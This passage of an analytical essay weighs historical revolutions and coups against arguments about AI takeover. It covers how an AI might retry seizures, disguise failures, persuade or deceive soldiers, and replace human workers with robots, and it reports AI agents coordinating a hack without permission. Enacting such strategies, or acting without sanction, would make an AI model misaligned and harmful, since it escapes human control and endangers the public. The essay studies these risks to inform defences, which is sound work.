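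Tallinn is the fairest test of Malaparte's theory that a trained squad can take any modern city. The squads were ready and had surprise, but they had far too few people to beat an army that fought. The three failures therefore partly support the second premise. Coordination and inactive defenders seem to have mattered more than numbers, since Berlin's huge crowds lost. But the rebels in Tallinn, who were coordinated but faced active defenders, also lost.

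Three failures chosen for their likeness to Petrograd do not give a success rate either. Socialist risings also took Helsinki in 1918, and communists came to power in Budapest in 1919, though neither group kept power for long. Kokotajlo's examples of conquerors raise the same problem. In his essay, he denies that there were many failed attempts for each success, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. Asked at his talk about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered about, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led one such party of about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, of whom only four survived.

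### How often coups succeed

Political scientists have counted coups much more carefully than uprisings or conquests. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's 2011 dataset, among the most widely used, lists 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. Naunihal Singh's separate count gives almost the same rate. That rate seems to strongly support the argument that seizure is easy.

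Powell and Thyne's figure is less useful here because they count only attempts by the military or other elites inside the state. They call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The communists in Hamburg and Tallinn were outsiders, so their risings would not count even if the data covered those years. October is hard to classify, because the Petrograd Soviet was not part of the government but had more control over the garrison than the government did. The success rate of about one half applies to people who already had soldiers, offices or both. No comparable count exists for outsiders, but they surely do worse.

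How easily an AI could seize power therefore depends largely on which of these groups it would resemble. An AI that ran a state's weapons or military communications would be an insider, much like the generals in Chile. A company's chief executive who had secretly made those systems loyal to themselves would also have an insider's advantages, whatever their official position. An AI that had escaped from a laboratory and controlled no institution would start out more like the communists in Tallinn. It would first have to become an insider, for example by hacking or recruiting people.

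Forethought also points out that mature democracies rarely have military coups, or even attempts, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The dataset therefore contains few of the countries most likely to build advanced AI. It provides no evidence on whether automation would make those countries more vulnerable, as Forethought fears.

### Waiting for a crisis and trying again

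People who think seizure would be easy for an AI have good replies to some of this. One is that an AI could wait. The LessWrong post acknowledges that Lenin failed for years until the war gave him his opportunity, but an AI could also fail for years until an opportunity came. Lenin did not foresee his. In a lecture in Zurich in January 1917, he told young socialists that his generation "may not live to see the decisive battles" of the coming revolution, and the tsar fell less than two months later. A group can benefit from a crisis it did not predict, as long as it is ready when the crisis arrives.

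But waiting has risks for an AI that Lenin did not face. A company may retire or retrain the AI before any crisis comes, people may get better at detecting hidden aims, and other AI systems may overtake it. The AI might have to act early, while its chances are still poor, or give up.

Another reply is that an AI could help cause the crisis. The LessWrong post argues that stable societies can become unstable, and that much of Lenin's writing is advice on how to destabilize them. It also argues that mass unemployment from AI might strain societies as badly as the early twentieth century did. But the Bolsheviks did little to cause the collapse of 1917, which was mostly a result of the war.

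Germany's part in 1917 is a better example of deliberately worsening a crisis. In April the German government let Lenin and about 30 other people cross its territory by train on their way home, hoping they would weaken Russia's war effort. It also gave money to Russian revolutionaries, although historians still dispute how much reached the Bolsheviks. This is close to the LessWrong post's idea of an AI that backs human proxies. The plan worked in that Lenin took Russia out of the war on German terms. But Germany had not created the unrest it was exploiting, and Lenin spent the next year calling for a revolution in Germany too.

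The strongest reply is that an AI could try many times. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 45 would give about a 90 per cent chance. An AI could perhaps make attempts in many countries, and copies of it would survive failures that would kill a human plotter.

This calculation assumes that nobody learns from a failed attempt, which is very unlikely. If governments became more careful after each failure and shut down the systems involved, the chance of success might halve each time, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on. Even an unlimited number of attempts would then have just under a 10 per cent chance of ever succeeding. Historically, the effect of failure has varied. The Bolsheviks recovered from July 1917 in less than four months, partly because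 the government needed their help against Kornilov. In Estonia, the failed rising of 1924 ended the communists as a serious force until the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

Copies of an AI could be easier to stop after a failed attempt than human rebels, because they share the same weaknesses. If investigators learned why one copy had attacked, they could check every other copy they could reach for the same cause. Being able to try many times would help an AI most if its failures looked like accidents or stayed secret, which is easier for small steps such as hacking a company than for a march on the capital.

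### Persuasion and coordination in 2026

The third premise is about abilities that advanced AI could have, and as of 2026 there is some direct evidence on one of them, persuasion. Persuasion matters here because the Military Revolutionary Committee won most of its power by talking to soldiers, as Trotsky did at the Peter and Paul Fortress.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and several groups of humans persuaded a total of 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead.

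Ordinary people moved the ratings by 4.7 points on average. The best performers from a persuasion tournament with more than 1,000 entrants moved them by 7.2 points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues themselves and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AI systems moved them by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of humans.

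The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might therefore be much smaller in a barracks meeting, where a speaker has to speak aloud and soldiers can interrupt. But an AI could write to every soldier in a garrison at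 once, while the committee had to find a commissar for each unit.

Moving opinion on a policy question by 13 points is also much easier than getting a soldier to disobey an order. Petrograd's soldiers risked arrest or worse, while the people in the experiments risked nothing by changing their minds. The soldiers also cared about what the other regiments would do, which a private chat cannot reveal. An AI would have to persuade many soldiers and also let each of them know that the others agreed. In Petrograd, soldiers learned this from the regiments' public votes.

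But someone trying to seize power usually needs most soldiers only to do nothing, and it is easier to persuade soldiers to do nothing than to fight. Lies might also work better for an AI than arguments. In Moscow, Ryabtsev's false report led the Kremlin's garrison to surrender. The experiments did not test anything like this. They make it more plausible that AI could talk defenders into standing aside, but they are far from proving it.

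There is also early evidence that AI agents can act together without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

None of these abilities would necessarily favour the attacker. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with humans, but a government under attack could use AI too. It could write to the same soldiers, correct false reports and, unlike Kerensky, check within seconds which units were still loyal. The Bolsheviks were better organised and better informed than the ministers they overthrew. Davidson and Forethought worry most about cases in which one group has much better AI than everyone else, and the argument from October depends on assuming such a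 gap.

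## The argument that holding is costly

A group with much better AI than everyone else could take a capital and still lose the country. Anyone who expects this can point to the civil war, just as people who think seizure is easy can point to October. Writers on AI have made parts of the argument without mentioning Russia. Nobody seems to have joined the parts together, but the whole would go roughly as follows:

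1. Taking Petrograd did not give the Bolsheviks the rest of Russia.
2. To hold Russia they needed millions of people to fight, work and hand over grain, and they had to persuade or force them to do it.
3. An AI that took a capital would need people too.
4. An AI takeover would therefore be long and visible, and people could resist it.

Russia is only one case, but socialists also took power in the capitals of Finland and Hungary within a year and a half of the October Revolution, and they were defeated in both countries. The dates and numbers for both come from general accounts.

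### Helsinki and Budapest

Finland had declared independence from Russia in December 1917 and had hardly any army of its own. On the night of 27 January 1918, Finnish Red Guards began taking over Helsinki with very little fighting, and the Social Democrats' leaders formed a revolutionary government. It soon controlled the industrial south and the largest towns. But several of the ousted ministers escaped to Vaasa, on the west coast. There General Gustaf Mannerheim, who had served in the tsar's army, was already disarming Russian garrisons and using their rifles to equip a White army.

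Each side eventually had 80,000 to 90,000 people under arms, in a country of about three million. The Whites introduced conscription in February and had more than a thousand German-trained soldiers. The Reds relied mostly on volunteers, who often elected their officers. A German division of about 10,000 men landed on the south coast on 3 April. The Whites took Tampere, the main industrial city of the interior, on 6 April. On 12 and 13 April the Germans captured Helsinki, the capital, which the Reds had held for eleven weeks. About 38,000 people died because of the war, more than one Finn in a hundred, and roughly a third of them were Red prisoners who died of hunger and disease in camps.

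The Hungarian communists took Budapest without fighting. On 20 March 1919 the Allies demanded that Hungary withdraw its troops from more of its territory, and the government resigned. The Social Democrats then agreed to merge with the much smaller Communist Party, whose leader, Béla Kun, was in prison. The next day they declared a soviet republic. It nationalised the large estates instead of dividing them among the peasants, who had little reason to defend it and often refused its new banknotes.

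Romania attacked in April and reached the river Tisza, about 100 kilometres from Budapest. Kun's government raised an army, largely from Budapest's factories, and drove back Czechoslovak troops in the north. On 20 July it attacked the Romanians across the Tisza. It had about 50,000 men and the Romanians had roughly 96,000, and the attack failed within days. The government resigned on 1 August, after 133 days in power, and Romanian troops entered Budapest soon afterwards.

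Both cases support the first premise, but foreign troops captured both capitals, so the cases are better evidence that a new government quickly needs an army than that its own people will refuse to obey it. An AI that seized one state would also face the armies of all the others, some of which have nuclear weapons.

Chile is a counterexample to the first premise. After the coup of September 1973, General Augusto Pinochet ruled for more than 16 years without a civil war, although his government killed about 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. The plotters already commanded the armed forces and the police, and they took over a state that still worked, whereas the state the Bolsheviks took over had largely stopped working. The premise is therefore most convincing when outsiders seize power or when the state has broken down. An AI that already ran a government's weapons and offices would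 start in a position closer to Pinochet's than to Lenin's.

### A high cost, mostly to other people

The Bolsheviks won their war, and their party governed until 1991. The second premise, that holding Russia took a great deal of effort, is true, but needing that effort did not prevent them from succeeding. It probably did make failure more likely, since they came close to losing at least twice.

Most of the harm also fell on other people, while the Bolshevik leaders stayed in office. Losses like these would deter an AI only if it cared about the victims or was harmed itself.

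An AI might well suffer more from economic collapse than Lenin's government did. The Red Army could still fight with rifles, horses and trains after Russia's large-scale industry had collapsed. An AI runs on advanced chips, which take a far more complicated economy to make. If it fought a civil war that wrecked the economy as badly, it might win control of a country that could no longer make its hardware.

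Seizing Petrograd helped the Bolsheviks fight the civil war that followed, because it put them in a better position than their rivals to build an army. An AI could build on its first gains in the same way. For instance, if it controlled a government, it could use public money to order robots before anyone understood who was placing the orders.

The Bolsheviks could perhaps also have avoided part of the war by accepting a coalition of all the socialist parties in the talks that the railway union forced on them. The Constituent Assembly might then have stayed open, and its deputies would have had no reason to set up a rival government in Samara. But the generals and the Cossacks would probably have fought any socialist government, and a coalition would still have had to choose between accepting the German terms and fighting Germany without an army.

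Holding Russia was therefore hard partly because the Bolsheviks decided to rule alone. An AI might offer people better terms than Lenin did, whether or not it meant to keep them, and so face less resistance.

### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

The third premise matters most, because nearly all the Bolsheviks' difficulties after October came from depending on other people. Bank clerks went on strike, soldiers went home and peasants sowed less grain.

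*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes this dependence as a general feature of states. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. Those people can refuse orders, overthrow the government or let someone else overthrow it, as the Petrograd garrison let the Bolsheviks overthrow Kerensky. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people is a large part of why states serve human interests at all, and that AI could gradually remove it without a coup.

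In his interview with AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. He does not name the government, but Ignatius Acheampong's seems to fit best. Acheampong took power in a coup in 1972. By 1977 prices were more than doubling in a year, and lawyers, doctors and other professionals went on strike against him. Fellow officers removed him in 1978, and after another coup the army handed power to an elected president in September 1979.

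If this is the right case, society's refusal to cooperate did end military rule, but it took more than seven years. Soldiers then overthrew the elected government on the last day of 1981. Davidson argues that refusal might not work at all against a ruler with very powerful AI, because he could replace the people who refused.

Forethought goes further and argues that a ruler with enough AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and could then replace even the loyal supporters who had helped with the coup. The ruler would no longer have to earn anyone's cooperation. Holding power would then be much easier than it has ever been, and Forethought thinks the new rulers might stay in power indefinitely.

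With AI, many of the Bolsheviks' problems would disappear. Robot soldiers would not desert to bring in the harvest or refuse to cross the ice to attack Kronstadt. AI secret police could read everyone's messages without hiring a quarter of a million people. An AI that seized power for itself would have one further advantage over a human ruler, because it could staff its offices with copies of itself. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain, all working around the clock.

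But these jobs would not all disappear at the same time. An AI could replace clerks first, because most of their work already happens on computers. In 1917 the civil servants' strike delayed Lenin's government by weeks, and a similar strike might delay a capable AI by hours. An AI would need machines to replace soldiers, miners and electricians, because their work is physical. Forethought says its argument concerns AI far more advanced than today's, including AI that can control robots as capable as human soldiers and labourers.

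A robot army would also need people to support it at first. In the spring of 1919 only about a fifth of the Red Army's men were fighters. The robots' equivalent of the other four-fifths would be the people who make their parts and ammunition, keep their batteries charged and repair them. Until machines can do those jobs too, the army's owner would depend on workers instead of soldiers.

### Power, chips and repairs

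A blog post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the best short case that AI depends on people. It responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI kills everyone on Earth within the same second. The post argues that this would be suicide for the AI, because people run the power stations, replace broken parts and manufacture the new ones. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones involves firms around the world, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

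The AI might be able to work all this out, but it could not be sure without testing. The post argues that people would notice such tests much more easily than a hidden aim. An AI learning to run its own electricity grid or chip factory would need one to practise on.

One reader replied that the post missed obvious partial solutions because it didn't consider the problem from the AI's side. This is partly right. An AI whose processors last for years might go that long without a chip factory. It could stockpile chips, shut off the electricity to everyone else and spend the time learning. Maintaining the power supply is harder to postpone, because a gas or coal plant needs fuel continually and storms keep bringing down lines. Without people to look after them, most kinds of power station would probably keep an AI running for only days or weeks.

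The AI could also force the people it needed to keep working. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks it would be hard, since the AI would need the cooperation of so many people in so many countries. The Bolsheviks got tens of thousands of the tsar's officers to serve them through wages, commissars and threats to their families. But those officers lived in territory the Bolsheviks controlled, while an AI that had seized only Washington or Beijing could not reach chip engineers in Taiwan.

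Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI-testing organisation METR, has proposed a measure of how much AI depends on people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and thinks it plausible within five to ten years. This is a harder standard to meet than most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition, which Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence quotes, requires AI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". An AI could meet that definition and still fail within a month if nobody did the remaining work.

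In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, agrees. Nobody has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to do so across the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres. If the guess is about right, an AI that seized power today would need the cooperation of several times as many people as the Red Army ever enrolled.

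They disagree about how long this will last. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years and thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which better AI could fix quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. Robots still lack anything like the human hand, and a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He also mentions a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them on a university campus. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from being everywhere.

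Lee's other argument is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Lenin's commissars had a mild version of this problem at the State Bank, where they did not know how many vaults there were. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

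The argument would be very different if AI needed fewer people. Cotra points out that if it needed only thousands, or hundreds, it could rely on a few who were willing or coerced. A few thousand people would be far fewer than the Red Guards of Petrograd. Lee doubts that the number can fall so low without full automation, because the last jobs are scattered across places such as a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be present when a machine breaks down.

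### Robots in late 2026

By late 2026 there were many industrial robots but few that could substitute for a person. The main count comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's first figures on humanoids and a forecast from Bank of America.

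| Robots | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation, 2025 | 5 million | International Federation of Robotics |
| Industrial robots installed during 2025 | More than 600,000 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Industrial robots installed during 2029 (forecast) | 806,000 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Humanoids sold for industrial and professional use, 2025 | About 7,000 | The Straits Times |
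| Humanoids shipped, 2026 (forecast) | 90,000 | The Straits Times |
| Humanoids shipped, 2030 (forecast) | 1.2 million | The Straits Times |

The Red Army also had five million soldiers on paper in late 1920. The robots are even less able to act as an army than those soldiers were, since most of them work in one spot in a factory and do a narrow range of jobs. They are also concentrated in a few countries. China installed 59 per cent of the new robots in 2025 and the United States about 6 per cent, so an AI that seized the American government would gain few of the world's robots.

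Many of the 7,000 humanoids were not doing productive work either. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to collect AI training data. Carmakers, among the first adopters, were testing between a handful and a few dozen in each plant.

Bank of America's forecast implies that shipments will almost double every year from 2026 to 2030, for a total of about 2.4 million robots. If they kept growing at that rate, the total would pass ten million in 2033 and thirty million in 2034. That would roughly match Cotra's guess about the number of people AI depends on, and within her ten years. But the calculation assumes that a robot is equal to a worker and that none wear out, which Lee disputes. The forecast for 2026 is also about 13 times the sales counted in 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of robot.

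The humanoid figures don't include military robots, which are harder to count. The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly their numbers can grow. Ukraine's government says the country made more than two million drones in 2024, and by 2025 both armies were also using ground robots to carry supplies and sometimes to attack. But people still steered most of these machines, and infantry still had to hold the ground. In April 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them.

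The third premise is therefore correct for now. An AI that took a capital in late 2026 would need large numbers of people to keep it running. But the premise depends on the state of robotics, and it could become false within a decade on Cotra's view or remain true for most of the century on Lee's.

### Ruling people or keeping them out of the way

The Bolsheviks wanted to govern, as do the plotters Forethought worries about. An AI might not want to govern anyone. It might only need people to be unable to interfere with what it is doing.

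Holding power is harder for a ruler who needs grain, taxes or soldiers, because the people who must supply them can do so badly or refuse. Russia's peasants got the Bolsheviks to end requisitioning this way, even though their revolts failed. An AI that wanted nothing from people would give them no such bargaining power. It would need the whole population to stay put, which is roughly what the Bolsheviks needed from most of the garrison in October.

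Even an AI that wanted only to be left alone would have to govern people while it depended on their work, in the sense of keeping millions of them at their jobs. It could stop only once it was self-sufficient or close to it.

Keeping people from interfering would also take resources. Peasants in Tambov tore up railway tracks, and power lines and fibre-optic cables run through far more places than railways do. An AI could guard a few sites closely, or disarm people so thoroughly that they could not attack. It could also kill them, which would take the fewest resources if it no longer needed anyone.

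### Time to resist

The argument's last step is that a long, visible takeover would give people the chance to resist. Even if all three premises hold, people might resist and still lose. Russians could see what was happening for years and fought on several sides, but the Bolsheviks won, partly because their opponents could not work together.

Strikes against an AI would also hurt the strikers, because the same grid supplies data centres, hospitals and homes. Similar worries held back the railway union and some of the State Bank's accountants in 1917, and might hold back power-station engineers even under an AI they hated. People could still cut power to particular data centres, which would do less harm to everyone else, but they would need to know which ones to target and be able to reach them.

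It is also doubtful that a long process would be visible. Forethought points out that building a military force today is slow and takes many people, so others would notice, but that AI could make it faster and more secret. In one of its scenarios, a company that has replaced its staff with AI spends its money on factories and general-purpose robots. The government sees it as a monopoly and wants to split it up. The chief executive then has the robots make thousands of small drones and uses them to take over the country.

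Anyone could have seen those factories. The company hid only what it might use them for, and until the last moment it may not have planned to use them that way. This also weakens AI Impacts' point that people would notice an AI testing whether it could support itself. If companies are automating mines, power stations and chip factories for profit, an AI would not have to arrange any tests. It could wait while people did the work and checked the results.

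The Bolsheviks seized power first and built their army and administration afterwards, suffering enormous losses while surrounded by enemies. An AI could reverse the order. If people had already handed most physical work and much of the armed forces over to machines it controlled, the slow work of building would be done before the seizure, and holding power might be easy from the first day. The Chinese Communists also built much of their state before they took the capital, although they had to fight for it.

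In that case the best time to resist would be before any takeover, while people could still refuse to buy the machines or attach conditions to the purchase. Forethought suggests that armies buy military robots from more than one supplier and design them with AI from more than one developer, and that no single person be able to command large numbers of them. Forethought says the robots should have a remote off-switch that humans control and that does not rely on the AI's judgement. It also wants governments to oversee any factory that could switch quickly from making general-purpose robots to making weapons, whatever its owners intend to make.
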